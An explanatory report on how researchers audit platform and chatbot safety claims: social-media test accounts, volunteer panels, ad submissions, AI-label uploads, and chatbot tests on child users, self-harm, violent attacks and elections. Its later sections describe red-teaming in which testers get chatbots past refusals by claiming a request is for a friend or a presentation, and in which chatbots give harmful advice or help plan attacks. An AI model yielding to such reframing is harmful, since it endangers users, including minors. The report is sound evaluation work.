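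According to the letter, the testers in that project followed 50 creator accounts that Snapchat had apparently recommended, searched for sensitive topics and watched for about 12 hours in total, mostly on two accounts. They reported 739 "unsafe" videos, a category that included sexual content, self-harm, plastic surgery and dangerous challenges. Snap accepts that such a test may be useful as a "narrow probe", but says it can't support broad claims about a typical teenager's experience. It adds that exposure to a risk is not the same as harm.

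Snap is right about the 739 videos. What an account sees depends on whom it follows and what it searches for, and two accounts can't show how much those choices vary among real teenagers. The total is also hard to interpret because it combines plastic surgery videos with self-harm videos. It is not a sound estimate of what an average 13-year-old sees in a week.

The argument is much weaker against most of the 86 feature tests, because a few failures are enough to contradict a safety claim. If even one stranger's account can find a teenager, that contradicts Snap's 2023 statement about mutual friends, however unusual the account is. The Times replication also makes it unlikely that a fault in a single account explains the results.

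Snap made a related objection to the 86-feature study, telling CNN that many findings came from "intentionally taking actions to bypass protections" in ways that typical users do not. But typical use is the wrong standard for contact rules, because most adults on Snapchat never try to reach an unknown child and the rules exist for those who do. Snap said in its letter that it acts against roughly 220 suspected cases of sexual extortion a day, so it regularly deals with the kind of people these tests imitate.

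The objection has some merit for the TikTok suggestions, which appeared after the test account had searched for eating disorders and self-harm. But the search protections are meant for children who make such searches.

The Heat Initiative combined its Snapchat test accounts with a survey of young people to learn what real users experience, as it explains in After Babel's *What Does a 13-Year-Old See on Snapchat in a Normal Week*. A third of the 1,016 respondents said they had seen or received unsafe content or messages in the past week, according to Creative Collaboration's *Snapchat survey* (2026). The survey is closer to what Snap asks for, but it relies on young people's memories and their understanding of "unsafe", and it can't identify which safeguard failed.

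Snap has better data and gives some of it in the letter. It says that views of severely harmful content fell by about 71% worldwide between December 2025 and June 2026, and that such content became about 63% less common in a representative sample of public Stories, which any user can watch. These figures don't measure contact between users, so they could be correct even if the username search still exposes teenagers to strangers. Outsiders can't reproduce the figures with test accounts. They would need Snap's records, or many real users willing to share what appears on their screens.

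## Volunteers' data, advertising archives and submitted material

In data donation, volunteers let researchers record what a platform shows them. The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology, built a volunteer panel called Citizen Browser and used it to check a promise about Facebook's group recommendations.

### Facebook's promise about political groups

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told Congress under oath that the company had stopped recommending groups devoted to politics or social issues. Facebook repeated the claim on 11 January 2021, days after the riot at the US Capitol.

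Test accounts are a poor way to check this claim, because Facebook tailors its recommendations to each person and a new account has no history. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes a method that uses real accounts instead. Paid participants from 48 states installed a program on their computers and signed in to Facebook through it. One to three times a day, the program opened the home page and the pages of suggested groups, then saved what Facebook displayed.

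In January 2021, The Markup reported that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook had recommended most often to more than 1,900 panelists in December were political. Among panelists who had voted for Donald Trump, almost a quarter of the top 100 were political. Facebook had not said how it defined a political group, so the reporters judged each one by its name, description and rules, and by its recent posts where they could read them.

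The panel did not represent the country well. About 95% of the people approached did not join, many because they distrusted the software or lacked a suitable computer. Only 28% of panelists had voted for Trump, compared with 47% of voters nationally. The panel therefore could not provide a reliable national rate, but it could still support a finding that Facebook broke its promise. Having too few Trump voters probably made Facebook look better, because they received the most political recommendations.

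The Markup checked again between February and June and published the results in *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021). Only one of the top 100 groups was now political, but just under a third of the 2,315 panelists had received at least one recommendation for a political group. Facebook replied that these groups made up just 0.2% of the groups recommended to the panel, and that it had recommended most of them to only one person. Both sides' figures can be correct, because Facebook had recommended more than 460,000 groups, and 0.2% of that is about 900, enough to reach a third of the panel.

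Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, later gave Congress internal documents that explained the failure. According to The Markup, which saw them, Facebook began investigating on the day the first article appeared and found two causes. Some of the systems that recommended groups were using one- or two-day-old copies of the list of political groups. Facebook also classified groups by their last seven days of content, so a political group that went quiet for a week came off the list. By Facebook's own count, this turnover accounted for almost 90% of the times users saw a recommendation for a political group.

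Some of these groups were therefore not political by Facebook's internal definition on the day it recommended them. But the seven-day rule, like Instagram's exemption for mutual followers, was not in the public promise. One of the groups was called "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024", which most people would consider political regardless of its activity that week.

Data donation also raises a privacy problem, because a volunteer's feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part. The Markup's software removed names, comments and personal photos before anyone looked at the data, and it deleted the raw recordings after a month. An outside security firm inspected the code. Companies can also make such projects difficult. Facebook had demanded that New York University end a similar project on political advertising, and Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its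 (opted-in) users* reports that a change to Facebook's code temporarily hampered Citizen Browser.

### Randomly assigned buttons on YouTube

A panel can show what people receive, but it is less useful for testing a control that people choose to use. Someone who keeps pressing "Not interested" on YouTube may see more unwanted videos than someone who never does, because people press it when they see unwanted videos. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning which control each volunteer uses.

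Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used volunteers' data for its 2022 study *Does this button work?*. YouTube says that people can manage their recommendations with its feedback tools. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos, and Mozilla randomly assigned what the button did. In each of four groups, pressing it sent YouTube a different kind of feedback. In a fifth, the control group, it sent nothing. A sixth group did not get the button.

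Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards. Research assistants rated 44,434 of these pairs, marking a recommendation as "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video.

| What the button sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among rated pairs | Share of bad recommendations prevented |
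|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 39% | – |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The middle column, which Tubefilter (2022) published, makes bad pairs look much more common than they were. For most of the rating period, Mozilla chose pairs that covered the full range from very different to very similar, so similar pairs were heavily over-represented. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that only about 2.3% of all pairs in the control group were bad. The 39% figure is not the share of what people saw that was unwanted, or the share of people who saw something unwanted. The comparison between groups is still fair.

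YouTube objected to the outcome measure. "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," its spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo, because doing so could create echo chambers. The objection is reasonable, since someone who rejects one horror clip may still want to see others, and Mozilla concedes that a single rejection should not necessarily suppress a topic. According to Mozilla, YouTube also hadn't expressly recommended the dislike button for this purpose, so the button's weak result doesn't contradict a clear claim by the company.

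"Don't recommend channel" is a much more definite promise, and the objection doesn't apply to it. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. Among volunteers whose button sent "Don't recommend channel", the figure was about 0.1%. The feature therefore removed roughly three-quarters of these recommendations, which is better than Mozilla's verdict of "inadequate" implies. Some of the remaining recommendations may have appeared because volunteers went back to the channel through a search, though Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain all of them.

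People who install an extension to study YouTube's recommendations are probably unhappier with them than most users. The volunteers were assigned to groups at random, so their unhappiness can't explain the differences between the groups. But the buttons might work better or worse for people who watch YouTube differently.

The experiment also measured how much a hard-to-reach control discourages use. Volunteers with the one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own menus. People varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant, but it became significant when Mozilla left out the heaviest users, with rates of 50 and 23. This supports the decision in the 2026 study of 86 safety features to fail those buried in settings.

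All these figures describe YouTube in 2022. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment to learn whether the buttons work now.

### Political advertisements in Facebook's archive

Some platforms publish records that outsiders can check against the platform's own rules. Facebook requires anyone who advertises about elections, politics or social issues to confirm their identity, declare the ad as political and say who paid for it. Its public Ad Library shows all ads currently running. After an ad stops running, the library keeps it for seven years if Facebook knows it is political and removes it otherwise.

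Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, used this library to measure how well Facebook caught political ads that advertisers had not declared. Edelson later worked on the study of 86 safety features. From July 2020 to February 2021, the team tried to copy every running ad once a day from pages that had run at least one known political ad, then checked each ad after 14 days to see whether Facebook had flagged it. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages.

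Facebook flagged 72,678 ads as undeclared political ads after they had started running. To check these decisions, three of the researchers applied Facebook's written definition to a random sample of 300 flagged ads from the United States. They judged 55% to be non-political and 22% to be political, and could not agree on the remaining 23%. About a quarter of the sample were ordinary commercial ads. Facebook may have flagged a few others because of a misleading word, such as the name of a shop called "Mayors". The paper's summary figure, that 45% of flags were correct, counts every disputed ad as correctly flagged.

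The researchers counted the ads that Facebook missed without judging their content. Facebook's rules require politicians and parties to declare every ad they run, whatever it is about, so any undeclared ad from a page that clearly belonged to a political actor broke the rules. Facebook caught 6,010 of these ads, or about 5%, and missed 116,963.

The missed ads were only about 4.5% of all ads from political pages worldwide, because most political advertisers follow the rules. Among pages that described themselves as political, Facebook missed 0.85% of ads in the United States, but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. A test run only in the United States would have made Facebook's detection look far better than it was.

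The team also used the archive to check Facebook's temporary ban on political ads in the United States, which began after the November 2020 election. The researchers found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the election and ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. They did not read all these ads, but the pages' history makes it very likely that most were political.

Their figures cover only part of Facebook's enforcement, because ads that Facebook blocks before they run never appear in the library. Facebook says it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States in the months before the election because the advertiser had not completed the identity check, so its overall record on undeclared ads is probably much better than 5%. The team's copy also lacked about a quarter of the political ads that Facebook's data service for researchers listed, partly because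 the website failed to load all the ads from very large advertisers.

Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* notes that ads Facebook fails to identify as political disappear from the library when they stop running. The researchers could count them only because they had saved copies while the ads were live. They acknowledge that Facebook's terms may forbid such automated copying, but argue that the public interest justified it. They collected no personal information about ordinary users and did not name individual advertisers.

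### Submitting forbidden advertisements

The archive can't show what happens when Facebook first reviews an ad, but a tester can find out by submitting one. Global Witness, a campaign group, writes ads that plainly break a platform's rules, submits them through an ordinary advertiser account, and withdraws them once the platform has decided whether to approve them. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, had earlier submitted ads to test Facebook's rules against housing discrimination.

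Before the 2022 US midterm elections, Global Witness and Cybersecurity for Democracy submitted 20 ads with false election information to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads* reports that TikTok approved 90% of them. YouTube rejected them all and suspended the testers' channel. The testers deleted their ads before anyone could see them, and New York University's ethics board decided that the project was not human-subjects research, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy.

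Withdrawing the ads protects the public but leaves any later checks untested. *TikTok, Facebook approve ads with US election disinformation, study says* (2024) reports that the group submitted eight ads to each of the same three platforms in 2024. TikTok, which bans all political advertising, approved four. Its spokesman told Fortune (2024) that this was a mistake in "the first stage of moderation" and that the ads never ran. A later check might have caught them. Le Pochat and colleagues found that half of the ads Facebook flagged had been running for less than two days, so its later checks do catch some ads quickly. Even then, the check is only partly successful, because people can see the ad before it is flagged.

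YouTube's passing a test in one country was a poor guide to how it would do in another. It rejected every ad in the 2022 American test while approving a full set of election disinformation ads in Brazil. In 2024 it approved every ad in a test before India's election, then rejected 14 of 16 in Ireland, where TikTok rejected none. Global Witness reported these results alongside a British test that both platforms passed. Le Pochat and colleagues found similar gaps between countries on Facebook.

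Global Witness found in 2024 that the companies' systems, especially Facebook's, had improved since 2022, according to Newsday. For *Brazil* (2026), published in August, Amnesty International submitted 15 ads in Portuguese to Facebook ahead of Brazil's presidential election. Fourteen contained disinformation and one was neutral. Amnesty used an account that had not confirmed its identity, and it scheduled the ads for a future date so that it could cancel any that Facebook accepted.

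Facebook accepted eight of the 14 disinformation ads, including three of the four that called for the military to take power. It held back the other six, along with the neutral ad, until the account confirmed its identity. None of its notices mentioned false content. The eight accepted ads are evidence of failure, but the other six do not show whether Facebook can recognise disinformation, because the identity check stopped them first. The test also does not show how many of the 14 ads Facebook would have accepted from an advertiser with a confirmed identity. Amnesty had received no reply from Meta when it published.

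Amnesty's test is also relevant to the rule that Le Pochat and colleagues studied. Amnesty declared none of its 15 election ads as political, and Facebook recognised only seven as such. Undeclared political ads could still get past Facebook's first review more than five years after Le Pochat and colleagues collected their data.

The neutral ad was useful because a filter that rejected everything about elections would get a perfect score on a test made up only of forbidden ads. YouTube's perfect score in 2022 could have come from this kind of blanket rejection, since the testers had neither confirmed their identity nor declared the ads as political. But one neutral ad is too few to measure wrongful rejections. Le Pochat and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which Matias and colleagues submitted 238 ads that the platforms should have allowed. Facebook wrongly prohibited ten of them, and Google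 none.

The approval rates are a poor estimate of the share of real disinformation that gets through, because the batches are small and the testers decide how blatant to make the ads.

### Uploading AI-made images and video

Testers have used a similar method to check whether platforms label AI-made material. Many makers of AI image and video tools have promised to attach hidden data to their output that identifies it as AI-made. The main technical standard for this is Content Credentials. Several social platforms have promised to read the data and show users a label.

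In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and they had to click to open the description to see the notice. None of the eight let users see the Content Credentials.

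The platforms had not all promised the same thing, though. The Post notes that TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use the standard to label AI-made video, so the missing labels contradict their claims. Meta and Pinterest had promised labels for images but not for video, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard. A viewer could be fooled on any of these platforms, but the test isn't evidence that they all broke a promise. It also can't show how often labels appear, because it used only one video.

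Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI-made images and video on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta often failed to label material made with their own tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

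Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what Indicator posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. All four had improved since October, but Instagram had not and labelled 15 of 105 images.

Indicator used several AI tools on several platforms, which helped show where the labelling system failed. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Those three platforms can evidently read the hidden data when it is present. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to material from its own AI website, which gives other platforms less information for identifying it. A platform's score therefore depends on the mix of tools tested, and LinkedIn would have scored 100% if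 Indicator had used only OpenAI's.

Both audits used only AI-made material, so they do not show how often platforms wrongly label real photographs. They also used material from companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no marks, so platforms probably label deliberate fakes less often than the audits found.

Testing labels raises an ethical problem because a label appears only on a published post, so strangers may see the fake without any warning. Submitted ads avoid this problem because the tester can cancel them before they run. Testers can limit the harm from posts by choosing trivial subjects and deleting the posts afterwards.

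Some of these results are out of date. In May 2026, YouTube announced automatic AI labels that appear above the description on long videos and over the picture on short ones, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. The new placement should fix the hidden notice that the Post found, and the automation may have raised YouTube's labelling rate, which Indicator last measured two months earlier.

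## Testing chatbot safeguards by conversation

Unlike an advertising platform, which either approves a forbidden ad or rejects it, a chatbot writes a new answer each time and can refuse a question in one conversation but give detailed help in the next. Its answers vary partly because the underlying model generates words with some randomness, which developers can adjust.

A chatbot's answer also depends on earlier messages in the conversation and, in some products, on saved memories, the age on the account or the user's country. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research on this by Adam Berinsky and two colleagues, who say it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. Answers can also change when companies update their models. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) measured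 how answers shifted over time, across updates and with different descriptions of the user.

Someone has to judge whether the chatbot's answer shows that the safeguard worked. This is harder than checking whether a parental alert arrived, because people can disagree about an answer that opens with a warning and a helpline number but then gives the details the tester asked for.

### Choosing the questions and the person asking

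Testers can ask a chatbot questions that ordinary people ask, or they can write adversarial prompts designed to get past a refusal. Before the US midterm elections, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, used ordinary questions, taking the exact wording from Google's top autocomplete suggestions. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) used both generic and adversarial prompts on six models. Readers need separate results for each kind of prompt, because adding adversarial prompts can worsen a chatbot's score even if most users see the same answers as before.

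Testers can present an invented user, or persona, through the account details or through the conversation, and a product could pass one kind of test and fail the other. Registering the account with an age of 13 tests whether the product uses the stated age. Typing "I am in the 4th grade" tests whether it reacts to what the user writes.

Single questions are easy to repeat, but they miss safeguards that weaken, or only start working, as a conversation goes on. Four leading chatbots gave a US government watchdog information for hypothetical attacks despite initial refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Longer use can also trigger safeguards, as with the ChatGPT alerts that came only on accounts with weeks of history. But long conversations soon diverge, especially if the tester follows the chatbot's suggestions, which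 makes it hard to compare two products fairly.

### Children who tell a chatbot their age

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether five chatbots do anything when a user turns out to be under 13: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. All five companies' policies bar children under 13, although Google lets them use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts.

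The team wrote prompts as if from children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match. For each age, five prompts included the child's age, birthday or school grade. Another six contained only hints of the child's age, such as a sum from second-grade maths or a question about a children's video game. For comparison, the team wrote ten prompts with hints that the user was a teenager and ten with hints that the user was an adult.

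In the short experiments, the researchers sent the chatbot one of these prompts, asked it to guess the user's age, and then asked for a short poem about dogs. The poem request tested for blocking, because a chatbot that had blocked the user would not write one. In the long experiments, they sent all the prompts for one age in a single chat, starting with the hints, and asked for an age guess after each. They ran everything three times between December 2025 and January 2026, for a total of 1,050 experiments and 4,890 exchanges of one message and one reply.

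The chatbots usually recognised a child who stated an age, but hints worked much less well:

| Child's age | Recognised as under 13 after one hint | After six hints in one chat | After one message stating the age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% | 92% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% | 95% |
| 11 | 3% | 7% | 96% |
| All | 19% | 42% | 93% |

When the child stated an age after giving the six hints, the overall figure rose to 99%. Any guess under 13 counted as correct, even if the chatbot guessed 11 for a five-year-old.

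No chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 experiments with a child. In two of them the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult involved or nearby, but neither reply mentioned parental consent.

Figueira and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the companies' policies. It clearly contradicts the ban on young children, since a child can type "i am 9 years old" and carry on. It is harder to tell whether the companies broke their promises about what they do when they discover a child. Perplexity, for instance, promises reasonable efforts to delete a child's information once it becomes aware of it, but outsiders can't see whether the information is deleted. The testers also asked the chatbots to guess ages, so the guesses don't show that the companies' other systems registered a child.

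That distinction matters under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, an American law that requires parental consent when a service has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a young child's personal information. Under official guidance, a company may have that knowledge if a child states her age, for example in a post. The researchers want regulators to clarify how this applies to chatbots.

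The testers also suspect "willful ignorance", meaning that the chatbots were designed to avoid noticing children. The chatbots were less likely to guess a user's age from hints when the user seemed young, yet they often answered children in childish language. In one case, ChatGPT worked out from a 2020 birthday that the user was five, then insisted that the user was 16 because the year was 2026. A calculation error would explain this case about as well as deliberate design, and the childish language may just be imitation of the user's style.

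The audit tested the chatbots only as signed-out users. Each experiment needed a fresh user, and creating 1,050 accounts was impractical, so the researchers' program opened a private browser window each time and controlled the mouse and keyboard. Any child can also use the chatbots without signing in, but the results don't cover protections that depend on an account, such as those based on a registered birth date.

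To test whether blocking was feasible, the team gave Gemini 3 written instructions to keep track of the user's likely age and end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. This version blocked the child in 59 of 60 short experiments with a stated age. In the long experiments, it blocked every child before the fourth guess, from hints alone, including the 11-year-olds whom the public chatbots had mostly missed. The five companies could therefore make much more use of what children type. They would still have to avoid locking out 13-year-olds, whom the researchers acknowledge may be hard to tell from 12-year-olds.

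### When a model does the scoring

Figueira and colleagues used a model to label most of the thousands of replies, since reading them all would be slow. Two researchers first independently labelled the replies from one of the three repetitions. They recorded the age group and numerical age the chatbot guessed, whether it guessed willingly, whether its language was childish, whether it blocked the user and whether it suggested talking to a parent. Their agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

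The two researchers resolved the differences between their labels and used the agreed labels as an answer key. Gemini 3's labels matched the key 94% of the time, so the team used the model to label the remaining two-thirds of the data.

An accuracy of 94% is enough for the main findings, but it is a single figure for six labels of varying difficulty. Reading off a number, for example, is easier than judging whether a reply is childish. The figure also can't show whether Gemini would have noticed a block, because the part that people labelled contained none, and a labeller that always answered "not blocked" would have got that label right every time. The poem provides a simple check here because anyone can search the replies for it. Audits of less visible failures need an answer key that includes some known failures, and a separate error rate for each label.

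### Three invented teenagers

*Fake Friend* (2025), a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, relied entirely on human scoring. The researchers registered three fictional 13-year-olds on ChatGPT's free plan. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one had become interested in alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and recorded conversations of up to two hours, sometimes taking up ChatGPT's own suggestions. When ChatGPT refused, they tried claiming that the request was for a friend or a presentation.

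ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts in these conversations. The centre counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning before supplying detailed, personalised plans, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. OpenAI replied that it was still refining the chatbot.

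Counting those answers as harmful despite the warnings seems right when a child has asked about suicide or self-injury. But the 60 prompts also include general questions about drugs that a health leaflet might answer, and the total counts every prompt equally. The centre also reported how soon harmful answers came, with the first coming two minutes after registration, but those times depend heavily on the order in which the researchers asked their questions.

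The project's best-known figure, 53%, comes from a test that used OpenAI's developer interface instead of the teen accounts. The interface lets a program send text to a model without using the ChatGPT app. To collect more answers, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts through it 20 times, and they labelled 638 of the 1,200 responses as harmful. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. The prompts had no registered age attached, and only one mentions a specific age, although several mention school or parents. The 53% therefore does not measure how often ChatGPT gave harmful answers to users it had been told were 13.

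The overall rate of harmful responses, 53%, depended more on the choice of prompts than on chance. Twenty-four prompts never produced a harmful response in 20 attempts each, so all 638 harmful responses came from the other 36 prompts, which produced them about 89% of the time. Replacing ten of the 24 with prompts that produced harmful responses as often as the 36 did would have raised the overall rate to about 68%. Repeating the prompts did show that the harmful responses were not flukes.

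Through the developer interface, 36 prompts failed, compared with 45 in the app, even though each prompt had 20 chances to fail through the interface. The centre suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make the model more compliant. That is possible, but the researchers had also pushed past refusals in the app, in conversations with a troubled teenager that had been going on for up to two hours. To isolate the app's effect, they would need to send the same single messages through the app and the interface.

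### Ten chatbots and violent plans

The centre used a more uniform script when it and CNN tested ten chatbots on requests for help with violent attacks. The researchers set up accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland, according to notes of the centre's talk published by Better Internet for Kids. They ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

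Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a script of four messages, two suggesting that the user might have violence in mind and two asking for practical help. The researchers ran each combination twice and collected 720 answers, or 72 per chatbot. Because every chatbot received the same messages, the comparison is fairer than one based on free conversation. The script also tests whether a chatbot connects a request with what the user said earlier, since a question about a building's layout can be innocent on its own.

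Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped in 100% of its answers and Meta AI in 97%. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude helped in half or fewer.

Claude did best, but the centre used "reliably" to describe how Claude discouraged violence, not how often it refused. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Claude refused in 68% of answers and actively discouraged violence in 76%. Out of 72 answers, that leaves about 23 without a refusal. Because the second percentage is higher, Claude must have discouraged violence in some answers without refusing. Kaun (2026) explains in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* that the researchers tested separately for harmful information and for encouragement of violence. A single score for "safe" answers would have hidden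 this difference.

The centre argues that Claude's refusals show such safeguards are technically possible. The argument holds against any company that says these scripts are too hard to handle, since a competitor's product refused most of them. It doesn't show how much the refusals inconvenience ordinary users. Sending the two practical requests without the two warning signs would help show whether a chatbot recognises the danger or refuses every question about weapons.

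Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models, so the percentages describe products from late 2025. The general problem has persisted. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026) reported that three in five AI models failed a different terrorism safety test by the group Tech Against Terrorism.

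### The app or the developer interface

A chatbot passes a test about violence by refusing, but when someone asks when to register to vote, it can fail by refusing as well as by getting the date wrong. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner measured both kinds of failure in seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search features. The research firm Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers about voting rules and candidates in 63 close races by late October 2026.

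In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The lower figure is closer to actual harm, but it depends on predicting how a voter would act on the mistake. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its voting answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Refusals, errors and blanks made up 32% of voting answers in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

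In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The testers said they got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* lists banners, which draw on information from the voting organisation Democracy Works, among Anthropic's election measures. A program that collects text through the developer interface would not capture a banner in the Claude app. But the testers' web results make the objection a much weaker explanation for the wrong answers. A banner could still help a voter who noticed it, so a full test of Anthropic's election safeguards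 would record the whole screen as well as the answer's text.

The interface used in a test determines which safety claims it can check. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, tells them not to encourage or enable self-harm. This rule applies wherever people use the models, so the 638 harmful responses in *Fake Friend* are fair evidence that the models do not always follow it. Those responses are weaker evidence about protections that depend on a teenager's account. The 45 failures in the app are more relevant to those protections, although they come from only three conversations.

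*Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), from the AI Democracy Projects, reports that experts and election officials rated half of the AI models' answers inaccurate. Testers had collected the answers through developer interfaces. Meta objected that its Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and not a place where the public would ask about elections. The testers replied, in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe used Llama 2. The model's mistakes therefore mattered, but those chatbots could have added their own safeguards, which the test would have missed.

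States United, an American election group, tested products that voters use, ChatGPT's free tier and Google's AI search, according to CyberScoop. States United's *AI and Elections* describes incomplete and inconsistent answers. Testing consumer products avoids Meta's objection, but collecting the answers takes longer.

Researchers who need thousands of answers can collect most of them through the developer interface and repeat a random sample of the prompts in the app. If the two sets of answers agree, the larger set is a reasonable guide to the version ordinary users get. If they differ, researchers should use the app results to judge whether a consumer safeguard works. The comparison can also reveal differences between the tested and released systems, including any the company introduced deliberately.

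## A before-and-after test of ChatGPT for Teens

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already spent weeks testing ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers. It then sent the same prompts again and could compare the new results with the earlier ones. Outside testers usually can't do this because they start testing a safeguard only after its release. The institute used the consumer product throughout, so OpenAI could not object that the testers had bypassed the app's protections.

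### What OpenAI announced

ChatGPT for Teens is neither a separate app nor a separate model. It is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on when a user registers an age from 13 to 17, or when OpenAI's software estimates that the user is under 18. OpenAI announced these safeguards:

| Safeguard | OpenAI's claim |
|---|---|
| Age prediction | Users whom the system estimates to be under 18 go into the teen mode automatically |
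| Homework reminders | ChatGPT can recognise a teenager taking a shortcut and redirect them to Study Mode, which gives hints and questions |
| Study Hours | Teenagers or parents choose times when Study Mode is on by default |
| Quiet Hours | Parents with linked accounts can schedule them |
| Parental alerts | Linked parents get alerts in "limited high-risk situations", and OpenAI is adding alerts about eating disorders |
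| Content limits | Safeguards reduce exposure to harmful material, including on self-harm, violence and sex |
| Relationship limits | No romantic language, no fostering of emotional dependence and no suggestion that the chatbot has feelings |
| Break reminders | Reminders encourage teenagers to step away |
| Image reminders | ChatGPT cautions teenagers against sharing private or sensitive images |

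Some of these features were not yet available on 18 August. The eating-disorder alerts went live on 10 September, and some features arrived more than four weeks after the announcement. According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI did not tell parents when each feature became available. Anyone who tested the eating-disorder alerts in the first three weeks would have recorded them as failing when they had not yet been released.

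The institute published its own questions on the day of the announcement. Common Sense Media wanted to know how easily a teenager could get past the homework reminder, how long alerts took, how often the system failed to send one, and how well it caught false ages. Readers can therefore see that the testers chose these questions before finding any failures.

### The same prompts, before and after

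The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each round. In the first round they used paid accounts, some registered to a 13-year-old with a linked parent and others to a 17-year-old without one. In the second they added free accounts and more ages. OpenAI was releasing the teen mode gradually, so the testers first confirmed that each account had it.

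The most careful part of the work concerns mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists went through 390 prompts in advance and decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Deciding this beforehand prevents a tester from lowering the standard after reading a sympathetic reply. The testers then recorded what each reply offered. These are the results for the 201 prompts, on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

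| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

About 20 fewer replies named a hotline after the launch, but only about six fewer offered any resource, because most replies without a hotline still pointed to a professional or a general medical resource. The institute's most quoted finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is correct for the teen mode, but ChatGPT was already missing 23% before the launch.

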